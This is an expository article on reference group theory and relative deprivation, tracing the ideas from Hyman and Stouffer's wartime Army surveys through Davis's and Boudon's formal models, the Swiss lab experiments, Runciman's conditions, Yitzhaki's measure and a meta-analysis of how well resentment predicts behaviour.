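# Reference groups: how people choose whose judgment to measure themselves by

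## What a reference group is

A reference group is any group whose position or standards a person uses to judge themselves, whether or not they belong to it. For example, surgeons in the capital are a reference group for a village doctor who feels poor compared with them, and company directors are one for a clerk who has adopted their opinions. The idea comes from American social psychology in the early 1940s. After 1950, many sociologists took it up and applied it to voters, farmers, scientists, journalists and heavy drinkers, among others.

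The idea of a reference group began as a way to explain people whose attitudes or self-esteem don't fit the groups they belong to. Social scientists had long assumed that people get their attitudes from their groups and judge themselves by their group's standing, and there is plenty of evidence for both principles. But Herbert Hyman's encyclopedia article *Reference Groups* starts with the exceptions, such as manual workers who vote Conservative ("Tory workers"), upper-class people who join revolutionary movements, and people who feel deprived despite doing better than most. If membership determined attitudes and self-esteem, such people would be very rare.

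Hyman, the social psychologist who coined the term, conceded that some of these cases need no new concept. The Tory worker may also be a churchgoer or a small landlord, and his vote may follow from that rather than from his job. An observer still cannot tell from a list of the man's memberships which one matters most to him, and the list leaves out every group he has never joined.

### Hyman's study of status

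Hyman's dissertation, *The Psychology of Status*, published as a monograph in 1942, examined how people judge their own standing. People are rich or clever only in comparison with others, so Hyman wanted to know whom they compared themselves with. He thought it was a mistake for the researcher to decide that in advance.

*Social Comparison and Influence in Groups* (Forsyth, 2000) describes Hyman's interviews. Hyman first asked his respondents whether they ever thought about their standing relative to other people. Over 80% said they did in at least one domain, such as money, intellect, looks, athletics, character, politics, sex or religion. Hyman suspected that many of the others did too but would not admit it. He then asked which people and groups they had in mind. Some named groups they dealt with every day, such as friends, neighbours, workmates and family. Others named broad categories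 such as race, occupation or class. One nurse compared herself with other nurses when judging her economic, intellectual and social standing, but most people used different groups for different domains. One man measured his intellectual achievements against those of academics in general and social scientists in particular.

Over half of the subjects compared themselves with particular individuals rather than a larger group. A few claimed to compare themselves with nobody, because they found ranking people distasteful.

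Hyman also ran an experiment in which he varied the comparison group. People's estimates of their own standing differed with the group, as the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani reported in a 1955 paper since published in Serbian as *Referentne grupe kao perspektive* (Šibutani, 2023). This is good evidence that a comparison group can shift a self-rating once somebody has supplied it, but it doesn't show which group people would have picked unprompted. The only evidence on that comes from the interviews, which depend on people knowing whom they measure themselves against and being willing to say so.

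### The vocabulary

A membership group is a group a person belongs to. A reference group is one a person uses as a standard of comparison or a source of norms, whether or not they belong to it. The same group is often both, as it was for the nurse. A reference individual is a single person who serves the same purpose; the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif called the glorified kind a "reference idol". By 1960 Hyman was complaining that researchers had almost forgotten reference individuals. They studied the friends and neighbours who talk people into things and neglected the distant figures people model themselves on without ever meeting.

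Theodore Newcomb, who had watched students at Bennington College move away from their families' politics, distinguished positive reference groups from negative ones. A negative reference group is one whose norms a person rejects and forms attitudes against. How much guidance it gives depends on the alternatives. An American who rejects the Republicans ends up siding with the Democrats, but rejecting one's parents doesn't show a person whose norms to adopt instead. Hyman hypothesized, without having tested it, that people in the second situation would have vague and inconsistent attitudes.

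A reference group need not be organised or even exist. It can consist of people who are dead or not yet born. Its norms then have to be imagined, with nobody to correct mistakes, and people often misjudge the norms of real groups too. Someone may seem deviant because they are conforming to a norm the group does not hold, or may conform by accident because they misread a norm they meant to break.

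Membership groups and reference groups also influence people in different ways. A union or a family can reward and punish its members whether or not they look up to it. A group that a person has never joined can't do this, so its influence depends on the person identifying with it. John French and Bertram Raven named this kind of influence "referent power" in 1959. *Reference Groups* therefore hypothesizes that the attitude a person holds reflects the reference group, while the attitude they express reflects the membership group. The Tory worker, for example, might express his workmates' political views but vote the way his employer does.

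### Yardsticks and standards

Harold Kelley distinguished two functions of reference groups in 1952. A group serves a comparative function when people judge their own position against it, and a normative function when they take their standards, attitudes and values from it.

A reference group can serve the comparative function alone. In Forsyth's example, a man who earns $40,000 feels affluent in a town where most people earn $20,000, but poor in an exclusive suburb. He compares his income with his suburban neighbours' even if he shares none of their opinions. A profession usually serves both functions. A young surgeon, for example, learns from other surgeons both what good work is and how well she is doing. As Shibutani observed in *Reference Groups and Social Control*, each occupational world has its own norms and its own ladder of prestige, and people on the way up measure their progress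 against their predecessors in that world rather than against outsiders.

The functions can be linked even more closely than that, because a group's norms may include rules about comparison itself, such as not measuring yourself against your betters or not looking down on those below. Some of Hyman's interviewees refused to compare themselves with anyone, apparently because they followed a rule of this kind. Other interviewees' politics clearly shaped which groups they compared themselves with.

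Most later researchers studied groups as sources of norms and neglected them as standards of comparison, which Hyman thought weakened surveys. For example, the index of socio-economic status adds a person's education to their occupation, so a man with little schooling in a high post gets the same score as a graduate in a low one. But the graduate is far more likely to suffer from relative deprivation, the resentful judgment that one has less than one deserves by some standard. *The American Soldier*, by Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues, had used this idea to explain soldiers' moods. Age also affects how people compare themselves with others. In 1960, not having gone to college was no disgrace among old people, but it was starting to be one among the young.

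### Older ideas, and Shibutani's dissent

Much of this predates Hyman. In 1890 William James wrote about the man who defies his family, his club and his "set" for the sake of conscience. James thought such a man is strengthened by the idea of other and better judges, perhaps very remote ones, who would approve. He also wrote that all progress in the social self consists in replacing lower tribunals with higher ones.

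Charles Horton Cooley's "looking-glass self", from 1902, has three parts. We imagine how we appear to another person, we imagine how that person judges our appearance, and we feel pride or mortification. For Cooley, the person who matters is the one we imagine, and he counted dead and fictional people as real so far as we imagine them. George Herbert Mead added the "generalized other", the shared standpoint of everyone in a common activity, which each participant uses to watch and control their own conduct.

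Cooley and Mead left open the question of who a person's others are. Kuhn, a follower of both, admitted in *The Reference Group Reconsidered* (1964) that they did not explain how these others are selected or whether the selection has any regularity, and that they gave few leads on how to find out. Hyman made the identity of these others something researchers could ask respondents about.

Shibutani, who belonged to Mead's tradition, thought the new concept had become muddled. In the 1955 paper he found writers using one term for groups that people compare themselves with, groups they want to be accepted by, and groups whose outlook they have taken on. He wanted to keep the term for the last of these. A reference group in this sense is a perspective that determines what a person takes for granted and therefore what they notice. An artist "born ahead of his time", for example, judges his work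 from the imagined standpoint of people who do not exist yet. Sharing a group's perspective also differs from wanting to be accepted by it, since members of a minority may despise a group and still see the world as that group does.

Shibutani cited an experiment by James Bagby as evidence that perspectives affect perception. Bagby had Mexican and American subjects look through a stereoscope at ten pairs of slides. In each pair, one slide showed an object familiar to most Mexicans, such as a matador, and the other showed one familiar to most Americans, such as a baseball player, with similar contours and shading. With a few exceptions, each group saw only the scenes from its own culture. The subjects had presumably grown up in those cultures, so the experiment leaves open whether an outlook borrowed from a group one has never joined would affect perception in the same way.

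In work with Alice Kitt in 1950, and at greater length in 1957, Robert Merton instead built a single theory to cover both the values that people take from others and the standards by which they judge themselves. Shibutani objected that calling these two "functions" implies that the groups involved are otherwise the same. He thought it obvious that the groups people compare themselves with and the groups whose norms they adopt form and change under different conditions. People can compare themselves with any familiar group, even if they have only a crude stereotype of it, but taking on a group's outlook requires some communication with it, even if only through books.

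This disagreement is partly about a word, as Shibutani half admitted. Hyman was willing to call the functions separate, and said they share only the fact that the person's choice of a reference point is key to both. That concedes most of Shibutani's point. Kelley's labels do no harm as long as nobody assumes that a finding about whom people compare themselves with also holds for whose values they adopt.

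### Is the explanation circular?

A researcher might explain a labourer's Conservative vote by saying that the middle class is the labourer's reference group. If the vote is the only evidence for this, the explanation is circular, and the researcher could have explained any other vote the same way. Sherif warned in 1953 that the concept was becoming "a magic term to explain anything and everything concerning group relations".

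Hyman repeated the warning, then came close to making the mistake himself. Survey researchers at the University of Michigan had found that people whose education and occupation do not match, such as graduates in manual jobs, have distinctive voting patterns and class loyalties. Hyman thought this was because such people feel deprived or not depending on whom they compare themselves with. The Michigan researchers preferred the explanation that these people had identified with several groups as they moved up or down in social position. Hyman wrote in a footnote that the finding demonstrates the usefulness of reference group theory under either explanation. But nobody had measured whose standards these people were using, and because the theory fits both explanations, the finding is a weak test of it.

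Researchers can avoid this problem by establishing the reference group first, without looking at the behaviour. Hyman recommended several methods, most of them a question or two long. Researchers can ask people which class they belong to and whether they ever think of themselves in class terms; the two answers together predict attitudes better than the first alone. In a study of the 1948 election in Elmira, interviewers asked people which of a series of groups were most important to them. The Michigan interviewers asked whether respondents "felt pretty close" to a group and how much interest they took in it. Answers to such questions predicted votes better than membership did, which is informative because the result could have gone the other way.

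Besides measuring identification, researchers ask respondents to guess how a group's members vote, since a person who does not know what a group stands for can hardly be following it. Hyman reanalysed the Michigan data from 1952 and found that members knew their group's voting norm better than outsiders did, and that churchgoers knew their denomination's norm better than members who did not attend. Outsiders who lived near a group knew more about its norm. Northern non-Catholics, for example, were more aware of a Catholic voting norm than Southern ones. The Michigan team also asked whether it was "all right" for a group's organisations to back laws and candidates, and the answers helped to predict what respondents did. Together these questions make the theory testable. A group should sway the people who feel close to it, know its norm and accept its right to have one, and it should have much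 less effect on everybody else.

Kuhn objected that the researcher usually supplies the categories and the respondent merely accepts them. Professors at the University of Wisconsin, for example, would give orderly answers if asked how their chances of promotion compare with those of colleagues who took their first degree there, but they may not ordinarily think of themselves as people with or without a Wisconsin degree. Kuhn suggested that "reference category" would be a more accurate name for what the surveys measured. He also wanted more research on the "orientational other", meaning the people to whom someone is most deeply committed and from whom they learned their basic vocabulary for describing themselves.

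Open questions solve much of this problem. In France, Eric Stern and Suzanne Keller recorded which groups people mentioned unprompted when discussing how satisfied they were. In a test Kuhn devised himself, respondents answer the question "Who Am I?" in whatever categories they choose.

Even when the measurement is good, some of what looks like a group's influence may be people's choice of a group whose values they already share. Ruth Hartley studied how far students at a large college adopted the college as a reference group, and found that they were more likely to do so when the values they saw in it matched their existing ones. Independent questions remove the circularity but don't solve this harder problem. To separate influence from choice, a researcher has to follow the same people over time or change the group by experiment, as Hyman did with self-ratings in 1942.

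## Why soldiers with better promotion chances were less satisfied

The best-known evidence for reference groups comes from the US Army in the Second World War, where a War Department research team under the sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed soldiers about army life. The team asked men whether a soldier with ability had a good chance of promotion in the Army. Promotion was slow in the Military Police and fast in the Air Corps, yet *The American Soldier* (Stouffer, 1949) reported that the military policemen gave more favourable answers. The difference also appeared among men of the same rank and similar schooling, so it could not be explained by one branch having more sergeants or more graduates.

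Stouffer argued that soldiers judged their progress against the men around them. *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation* (Pettigrew, 2015) recounts that military policemen rarely met air corpsmen, so they compared their promotions with those of other military policemen. This explains why the military policemen didn't envy the air corpsmen, but air corpsmen who compared themselves only with each other had no obvious reason to be unhappy.

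The other half of the explanation is how common promotion was within each branch. Berger and Diekmann (2015), in *The Logic of Relative Frustration*, explain this through the men who missed out. A private in the Military Police was in the same position as most of his comrades, while a private in the Air Corps could see that many men around him had moved up and he had not. The same reasoning applies to the men who were promoted. A sergeant in the Military Police had risen higher than most of his comrades, but a sergeant in the Air Corps had only kept pace with many of his.

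The surveys also showed that Black soldiers in southern camps were more satisfied than those in northern camps, even though the South of the 1940s was tightly segregated. According to Pettigrew, Stouffer reasoned that Black soldiers in the South compared themselves with Black civilians there, not with Black soldiers in the North, whom they never saw. Most of those civilians were poor and had few rights, so the soldiers were fairly well off by comparison.

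Both explanations assume that people compare themselves with whoever is close at hand, but more than one group can be close at hand. The military policeman is supposed to compare himself with his comrades, and the Black soldier with civilians in town. Yet the white officers who commanded most Black units were at least as close as those civilians, and a Black soldier who compared himself with them would have had good reason for resentment. Something besides closeness must explain why Black soldiers didn't make that comparison, and the survey answers don't show what it was.

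### From interpretation to theory

Stouffer distrusted grand theory and used relative deprivation to explain particular results after he had seen them. Pettigrew calls it a "post hoc explanation". In a 1950 essay, Robert Merton and Alice Kitt (who later published as Alice Rossi) looked for what these explanations had in common. In each, soldiers judged their own situation against some group's, so Merton and Kitt treated relative deprivation as a special case of reference group behaviour. This raised the general question of when people compare themselves with their associates, with others of the same rank, or with people they have never met. The essay also used the surveys' data on conformity and later promotion. Hyman credited its "elegance and systematic formulation" with making the reference group concept fashionable in the 1950s.

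The essay did not provide evidence of whom the soldiers compared themselves with. Merton and Kitt had to assume that military policemen compared themselves with other military policemen and air corpsmen with other air corpsmen, that a private measured himself against the men promoted over him and not just against other privates, and that Black soldiers had local civilians in mind. Hyman had asked his interviewees whom they compared themselves with, but the promotion question did not cover this. Merton and Kitt therefore guessed the comparison group from the same answers it was supposed to explain, which is the circularity Sherif complained about.

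One solution is to use the idea to predict something new. Merton (1949), in *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range*, gives the example of a mass disaster. If people judge their losses by those of others in a comparable position, then, contrary to common sense, a family with serious losses may feel less deprived than one with smaller losses, provided it is surrounded by people who have lost even more. This is most likely in the area of greatest impact. Researchers found that the feeling of being better off than others rose with a family's actual loss and fell only in the category of highest loss. News coverage strengthened the pattern because it concentrated on the people who had suffered most, which gave everyone else a group to compare themselves with favourably.

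The disaster result is better evidence than the promotion result, because feeling better off than others is itself a comparison, while an opinion about promotion in the Army may not involve one. The predicted pattern is also one that few people would have expected without the theory.

### Davis's model

In 1959 the sociologist James Davis put the promotion argument in mathematical form. Suppose that members of a group compare themselves with each other at random, and that a share p of them have been promoted. An unpromoted member then has probability p of making the comparison with a promoted one. Since unpromoted members are a share 1 − p of the group, the comparisons that cause grievance are a share p(1 − p) of the total.

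If a quarter of the group has been promoted, the share of aggrieved comparisons is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. If half has, the share is 0.50 × 0.50, or 25%. Doubling the promotion rate from 25% to 50% therefore raises the share by a third. Above 50% the share falls, returning to 19% at a promotion rate of 75%, because fewer people are left without a promotion. The group with the higher promotion rate has more aggrieved comparisons whenever the two groups' rates add up to less than 100%.

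The higher the promotion rate p, the worse things get for the people who miss out. When 90% of the group is promoted, nine in ten comparisons for the remaining tenth are with someone who did better.

People with promotion also compare themselves with people without it, equally often in total, and presumably enjoy it. If each painful comparison counts as −1 and each pleasant one as +1, then at a promotion rate of 25% the average score is −0.25 for people without promotion and +0.75 for people with it. At 50%, the averages are −0.50 and +0.50. Both ranks are less happy in the group with more promotion, but the average across the whole group is zero in both cases. So the model explains why air corpsmen were less content than military policemen *of the same rank*. Explaining why a whole branch would be less content requires the further assumption that falling behind hurts more than getting ahead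 pleases.

### Boudon's model

In Davis's model, people don't change their behavior when promotion becomes more common. The French sociologist Raymond Boudon proposed in 1977 that better opportunities encourage more people to compete, and that this can create more losers than winners.

In a simple version, 20 people may each pay 1 to compete for prizes worth 5 each, and they keep entering as long as the expected return covers the cost. With one prize, five people enter and four lose. Each additional prize brings in five more people and produces four more losers, until at four prizes all 20 people have entered and 16 lose. After that, each extra prize turns one loser into a winner. Ten prizes leave 10 losers, and it takes 16 prizes to bring the number back down to four.

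When the number of prizes goes from two to four, the competitors as a group gain nothing, because they collect 10 more in prizes and spend 10 more on entry. They would do better to draw lots for the right to enter, but Boudon's competitors have no way to make a binding agreement.

Real competitors often have to decide without knowing how many others will enter. Werner Raub analysed this case as a formal game in 1984, and Berger and Diekmann illustrate it with six players. A player who stays out gets 6.5 Swiss francs, one who enters and wins gets 9, and one who enters and loses gets 5. Entering therefore gains 2.5 francs or loses 1.5 compared with staying out, so it is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above three in eight. With a single prize, this holds against one rival but not against two. Since the players are identical and can't communicate, the rational solution is for each to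 enter with the same probability, set so that entering pays the same on average as staying out. That probability is 0.429 with one prize and 0.889 with two, so doubling the prizes raises the expected share of losers in the group from 26.2% to 55.5%.

In Boudon's model, extra prizes just reduce the number of losers if everyone would enter anyway. If the prize is only mildly tempting, entry grows in proportion to the number of prizes, and the same share of entrants lose. The paradox arises only when the prize is worth much more than the cost of entry and the number of prizes rises from a low level. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect more opportunity to cause frustration.

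Later theorists varied the assumptions. Kenji Kosaka found that the effect is weaker when competitors start out unequal. Kazuo Yamaguchi then showed that this is true only where open contests matter more for getting ahead than sponsorship from above, and that the reverse holds where sponsorship matters more. Gianluca Manzo's simulations produced more frustration when people compared themselves with a local network than with everybody. Berger, Diekmann and Wehrli (2024) cite work by Kasper Otten in which the effect was also stronger when competing required little investment. In *The logic of relative frustration revisited*, Otten (2023) concluded that earlier analyses found the effect especially when opportunities improve from a low to a medium level and pursuing them takes little investment, but he disputed the basis of those analyses and proposed a revision of the model.

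### Testing Boudon's model in the laboratory

Nobody tested this on people for decades, until Berger and Diekmann ran what they believed were the first experiments, with mostly Swiss students in groups of six. Each student chose whether to compete, and a random draw picked the winners from those who entered. In the first experiment, 72 students played six rounds and could lose money. The second used the payoffs described above, with 60 students who played once and could not lose money overall. The third, also with 60 students, raised the winner's payoff to 10 francs. With two prizes, entering is then the better choice whatever the others do, because even if all six enter, each has a one in three chance of winning and an expected payoff of 6.67 francs.

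| Experiment | Prizes | Predicted losers | Observed losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23.0% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 50.0% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 16.7% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 55.5% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 38.4% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 66.7% | 40.0% |

More people entered when there were more prizes, as Boudon predicted, but the increase was too small to produce the large rise in losers that he expected. Under his model, 83.3% should have entered the first experiment when there were two prizes, but only 54.9% did. In the third, everybody should have entered, but only 73.3% did. The second experiment came closest to the prediction, with 14 losers among 30 players when there were more prizes and 10 among 30 when there were fewer, but this difference is not statistically significant. In the third experiment, there were 12 losers with more prizes and 11 with fewer.

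The students' caution is understandable. In the solution for the second experiment, entering and staying out have the same average payoff, so a cautious player loses nothing by staying out. Even in the third, a player who expected everyone else to enter would lose only 0.17 francs by staying out. People competing for a career may respond more strongly than students competing for a few francs. The experiments are therefore fairly weak evidence against the model outside the laboratory, though they show that the paradox is less automatic than the theory suggests.

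Berger and Diekmann then questioned whether the number of losers was the right measure of frustration. Boudon counted only people who competed and failed, but those who stayed out can also envy the winners. To include every comparison, Berger and Diekmann used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that adds up the gaps between all pairs of people. In a group with only two ranks, this sum is proportional to p(1 − p), so it roughly extends Davis's formula to more than two outcomes. Measured this way, going from one prize to two did increase frustration. The coefficient rose from 0.106 to 0.140 in the second experiment and from 0.128 to 0.161 in the third. In the first, where negative payoffs made the Gini hard to interpret, the variance of payoffs rose from 9.18 to 13.05.

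This result does little to support the paradox. The new measure was chosen after the original prediction had failed, and it measures how unequal the payoffs were, not how anyone felt about them. The result shows that better opportunities can increase inequality within a group, but it doesn't show whether that inequality makes people unhappy, which is what needed testing.

When participants were asked how satisfied they were, winners were the most satisfied, losers the least, and people who had stayed out were in between. But the amounts of money they received followed the same order, so the ranking would have been the same even if nobody had compared themselves with anyone else.

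Boudon's model also fits the Army result less well than Davis's does. It predicts a change in how hard men worked for promotion, which the surveys did not measure. Winners in Boudon's model also get the same payoff however many other winners there are, so it doesn't explain why a sergeant in the Air Corps would be less content than a sergeant in the Military Police. Davis's model does, because a promoted man has fewer people to look down on when promotion is common.

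### Expectations as a rival explanation

Frustration under improving conditions may have nothing to do with reference groups. Émile Durkheim, who observed that suicide rates rose during rapid economic growth, and Crane Brinton, a historian of revolutions, both thought that people's expectations can rise faster than their circumstances improve. On this account, an air corpsman expects promotion because the promotion rate is high, and he is disappointed when it doesn't come. He is comparing his position with what he expected, so he would feel the same even if he never saw a promoted comrade.

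The classic case of the paradox is Alexis de Tocqueville's claim that improving conditions helped cause the French Revolution, but disappointed expectations may explain it better than comparison with other people. Historians dispute his facts. In one account that Berger and Diekmann cite, the French economy improved over the eighteenth century and then stagnated in the 1780s. People who had grown used to improvement would have been disappointed when it stopped, whether or not anyone near them was still getting richer.

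Losers in Boudon's model suffer in both ways, since they hoped to win and they can see who did. Berger and Diekmann therefore call the result "relative frustration" rather than "relative deprivation", which, in the usage they trace to W. G. Runciman, usually means frustration from comparison with other people. Their experiments could not separate the two sources of frustration. To do that, researchers would have to tell people the same odds of success and vary how many winners they see, or show them the same winners and vary the odds they were led to expect.

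The attitudes of promoted soldiers give some reason to prefer the comparison explanation to the expectations one. Sergeants in the Air Corps already had the promotion that a high promotion rate would have led them to expect, yet they viewed promotion less favorably than sergeants in the Military Police did. Defenders of the expectations explanation can reply that the Air Corps sergeants now expected the next promotion too, and the surveys can't rule that out.

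Another possible explanation is that the soldiers weren't expressing grievance. The team asked whether a soldier *with ability* had a good chance of promotion. When a branch promotes a large share of its men, some of them will be mediocre, and their comrades will notice. An air corpsman could therefore say that ability had little to do with promotion while being happy with his own rank.

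## When comparison turns into grievance

A comparison leads to a complaint only if the person thinks the gap is wrong. A soldier can notice that his comrades have risen in rank without resenting it. Medical students know that the surgeons who teach them earn far more, and few of them feel cheated. The Army surveys didn't separate noticing a gap from resenting it, because their questions were about chances of promotion and not about fairness or anger.

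Relative deprivation requires resentment as well as a gap between what a person has and what others have. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, distinguish this resentment from envy. An envious person thinks about the people who have more, while a resentful person thinks about the system that gave it to them. People often voice resentment in public because it appeals to justice, but they tend to keep envy to themselves.

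### Runciman's conditions

The British sociologist W. G. Runciman gave the best-known definition in his 1966 book *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice*. Roughly, a person is relatively deprived of something when:

- they do not have it;
- they see somebody else as having it;
- they want it;
- they think it feasible that they should have it.

Yitzhaki (1979), in *Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient*, quotes Runciman's full definition. The "somebody else" in it can be oneself in the past or in an expected future, and the belief about what that person has can be mistaken. The definition covers an air corpsman who is disappointed only because he expected a promotion, although later writers often reserve "relative deprivation" for comparisons with other people.

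Feasibility is the least obvious of these conditions. A tenant who wants a house like her neighbour's, and thinks she could get a mortgage, is relatively deprived of a house. If she thinks no bank would ever lend to her, she may be sad about it, but she isn't relatively deprived in Runciman's sense.

None of the conditions involves fairness. An apprentice electrician lacks a qualified electrician's wage, sees others earning it, wants it and believes she can get it. She meets all four conditions, yet she may think the older workers have earned their pay. Later theorists added fairness to the account. Faye Crosby proposed in 1982 that people must feel they deserve what they lack. Robert Folger proposed in 1987 that people resent their situation when they can imagine a better outcome and a more legitimate procedure that would have produced it, and see little prospect of improvement soon. Feather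 came to the same subject from research on how observers judge "tall poppies", meaning people of high status, and argued in *Analyzing relative deprivation in relation to deservingness, entitlement and resentment* for closer attention to deservingness and entitlement.

People distinguish what they expect from what they think is fair. Joanne Martin asked employees of a manufacturing company to draw up one pay plan they expected and another they thought was fair, and the two plans differed significantly.

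Runciman also distinguished egoistic deprivation, which concerns a person's own position, from fraternal deprivation, which concerns the position of their group. A person can feel both. An office worker who resents earning less than a colleague feels egoistic deprivation. One who resents manual workers as a class for overtaking office workers feels fraternal deprivation, even if her own salary is excellent.

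It isn't always obvious whether a survey has measured a personal grievance or one about a group. A woman who says she is worse off at work than the men in her company may be speaking for herself or on behalf of women. Someone with a personal grievance might look for another job, while someone with a grievance about her group has more reason to join a protest.

### Did narrow comparisons keep resentment low?

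Runciman wanted to know why people put up with so much inequality. His main evidence was the history of inequality and grievance in England from 1918 to 1962, which he checked with a 1962 survey of England and Wales. Rose (2006) summarises the questionnaire in *Social Comparisons and Social Order*. Interviewers asked whether any other sorts of people were doing noticeably better than the respondent's family, who those people were, and whether the respondent approved. They also asked whether manual workers were now doing much better than white-collar workers, and what sort of people could afford each item on a list of goods, from a fridge to a fur coat for one's wife.

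Few of Runciman's respondents thought others were doing better than they were, and people with low incomes were especially unlikely to think so. Most compared themselves with people in similar situations. Runciman concluded that they didn't realize the full extent of inequality, and that this kept resentment low. In the 1970s W. W. Daniel and Martin Harrop again found that people compared themselves with a narrow range of others, even though government incomes policies had made relative pay a major political issue.

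Some of the questions may have encouraged narrow answers. One was about the income necessary for a proper standard of living "for people like yourself". But respondents could name anyone when asked who was doing better, and they still named few people.

Later surveys support the claim that people underestimate inequality. In 1999 the British Social Attitudes survey asked what people in various jobs earned and what they should earn. Rose gives the average answers next to the actual figures:

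| Occupation | Actual earnings (£000) | Estimated earnings (£000) | Deserved earnings (£000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 10.3 | 9 | 12 |
| Unskilled factory worker | 13.1 | 10 | 12 |
| Skilled worker | 18.0 | 15 | 18 |
| General practitioner | 50.8 | 35 | 40 |
| Appeal Court judge | 139.9 | 80 | 50 |
| Chairman of a large corporation | 555.0 | 125 | 75 |

Respondents' average estimates of pay were fairly accurate for ordinary jobs but far too low for top ones. On average, they thought a chairman earned about 14 times as much as a shop assistant, when the real ratio was over 50. Individual guesses varied enormously, from £13,000 to £200,000 for a general practitioner.

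These figures also show the limits of Runciman's explanation. Respondents thought the chairman should earn about six times as much as the shop assistant, so they already believed the gap was more than twice as large as it should be. If ignorance were all that prevented resentment, the inequality they did know about should have caused plenty of it. Yet in answers to another survey question, about the important issues facing government, redistributing income ranked well below health and education.

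Runciman may also have reversed cause and effect. People who think the ranking is fair, or that nothing can change it, have little reason to compare themselves with those at the top. Some of Hyman's interviewees had chosen their comparison groups to suit their politics. People can also compare themselves with those above them and still accept the difference. In Martin Patchen's study of industrial workers, described in *Reference Groups*, a worker who earned less than someone older or better educated could regard the difference as justified. Comparisons with better-paid people of the same age and education caused more dissatisfaction.

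Richard Sennett and Jonathan Cobb similarly found that manual workers in Boston believed they were inherently less capable than the people above them. In the 1980s, Rose and his colleagues at the University of Essex found that many Britons thought the distribution of rewards was unjust but couldn't be changed, an attitude the researchers called "informed fatalism". By Runciman's own fourth condition, such people would feel little relative deprivation however widely they compared themselves, because they don't think a better share is feasible.

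Harrop tested the argument more directly. He expected people with narrower comparisons to be more satisfied, and satisfied people to be less supportive of egalitarian policies. But he found no relationship between how narrowly people compared themselves and how satisfied they were. He explained this by arguing that people compare their finances with their own past more than with other people's. The finding is a serious problem for Runciman, whose explanation depends on a link between comparison and contentment.

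A small study forty years after Runciman's survey raises a similar doubt. For *Inequality and Quiescence* (2007), Pahl, Rose and Spencer interviewed six working parents and ran four focus groups. Participants still compared themselves narrowly in many ways and knew little about the true extent of inequality. Narrow comparisons can explain why they did not resent the super-rich, but not why they also did not resent people closer to them who had done better. The sample is far too small to represent Britain, though, and the researchers meant the study as a pilot for a larger one.

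### Yitzhaki's measure

The economist Shlomo Yitzhaki turned part of Runciman's idea into a formula. Runciman had written that the more people a man sees promoted when he is not, the more comparisons he can make that will leave him feeling deprived. Yitzhaki applied this to income by treating each unit as something a person either has or lacks. The deprivation from lacking a unit equals the share of the group that has it, and a person's total deprivation is the sum of these shares over all the units they lack.

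Suppose that four people have incomes of 20, 30, 40 and 110. The person on 40 lacks the 70 units between 40 and 110. One person in four has each of those units, so the total is 70 × 0.25, or 17.5. There is a quicker way to get the same answer, which is to add up the amounts by which others exceed the person's income and divide by the size of the group:

D(y) = (sum of the excesses of all incomes above y) ÷ n

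The result depends heavily on who is in the reference group. The table shows each person's deprivation when the group includes everyone and when it excludes the richest person.

| Income | Deprivation in the group of four | Deprivation without the richest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 22.5 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 17.5 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | – |
| Average | 17.5 | 4.4 |

The example illustrates Runciman's argument. If the three poorer people stop comparing themselves with the richest, their deprivation falls sharply although nobody's income has changed. For the person with an income of 40, it falls from 17.5 to zero.

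Yitzhaki proved that average deprivation always equals mean income times the Gini coefficient. The proof is easy to follow with four people. The gaps between the six pairs are 10, 20, 90, 10, 80 and 70, which add up to 280. Each gap counts once, as part of the poorer person's deprivation. Dividing by four to get the individual scores and by four again to average them gives 280 ÷ 16, or 17.5. The Gini coefficient is the same 280 ÷ 16 divided by the mean income of 50, which is 0.35. Multiplying it by 50 gives 17.5 again. (The person on 40 has exactly the average score here only by coincidence.)

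The formula has some odd consequences. If all four incomes double, the Gini coefficient stays the same but average deprivation doubles to 35. If the person on 20 gets a raise to 25, the person on 40 is as deprived as before, because only people with higher incomes than hers count. A transfer between two people who are both richer than her doesn't change her deprivation either, as long as both stay richer.

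A bigger limitation is that the formula measures the income gap but not whether people resent it. It assumes everyone wants more income, and it leaves out whether they think they could get it or deserve it. The apprentice who accepts her wage has the same score as one who is furious about it. A researcher also has to decide who belongs to the reference group, and as the table shows, that decision can change the answer completely.

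### How well resentment predicts what people do

Smith and colleagues tested whether this distinction matters by combining the results of earlier studies. They found more than 860 and kept 210, covering 186,073 respondents. They excluded 202 studies that had inferred deprivation from facts such as income or education without asking people how they felt. By that rule, a Yitzhaki score calculated from incomes alone would not count as relative deprivation.

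In the remaining studies, people who felt more deprived were slightly more likely to protest, dislike other groups, break rules or be in poor health. The average correlation was 0.11 across studies and 0.14 across independent samples, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the differences between people, so critics had good reason to call the effect weak.

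Smith and colleagues blamed the measures, because many researchers had asked people to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from the worst possible life to the best. The ladder shows how far people are from what they would like, but not whether they think they deserve better. Measures that included feelings or judgments of unfairness predicted individual behaviour with an average correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.07 for measures of the perceived gap alone. For attitudes towards other groups and the political system, the average was 0.15 for measures that included unfairness and 0.10 for those that covered only the gap.

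A question about the gap groups people who accept it with people who resent it. If only those who resent it are inclined to act, including the others weakens the correlation. Separating the two groups should therefore give a stronger correlation, and it did.

Correlations were also stronger when tests matched the kind of deprivation to the outcome. Feeling personally deprived should predict personal behaviour, and feeling that one's group is deprived should predict protest. Tests that measured feelings, matched deprivation to outcome in this way and used reliable questions had an average correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.08 for tests that did none of these. In the nine projects that asked directly about anger or resentment, the average was 0.34, although those projects had only 2,036 respondents in total.

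Not all the results support the theory. Including feelings barely changed the correlation with collective action, which was 0.14 with them and 0.15 without, even though resentment ought to matter most in protest. Some of the stronger correlations may also arise because people in a bad mood give gloomy answers to every question, whether it is about their pay or their health.

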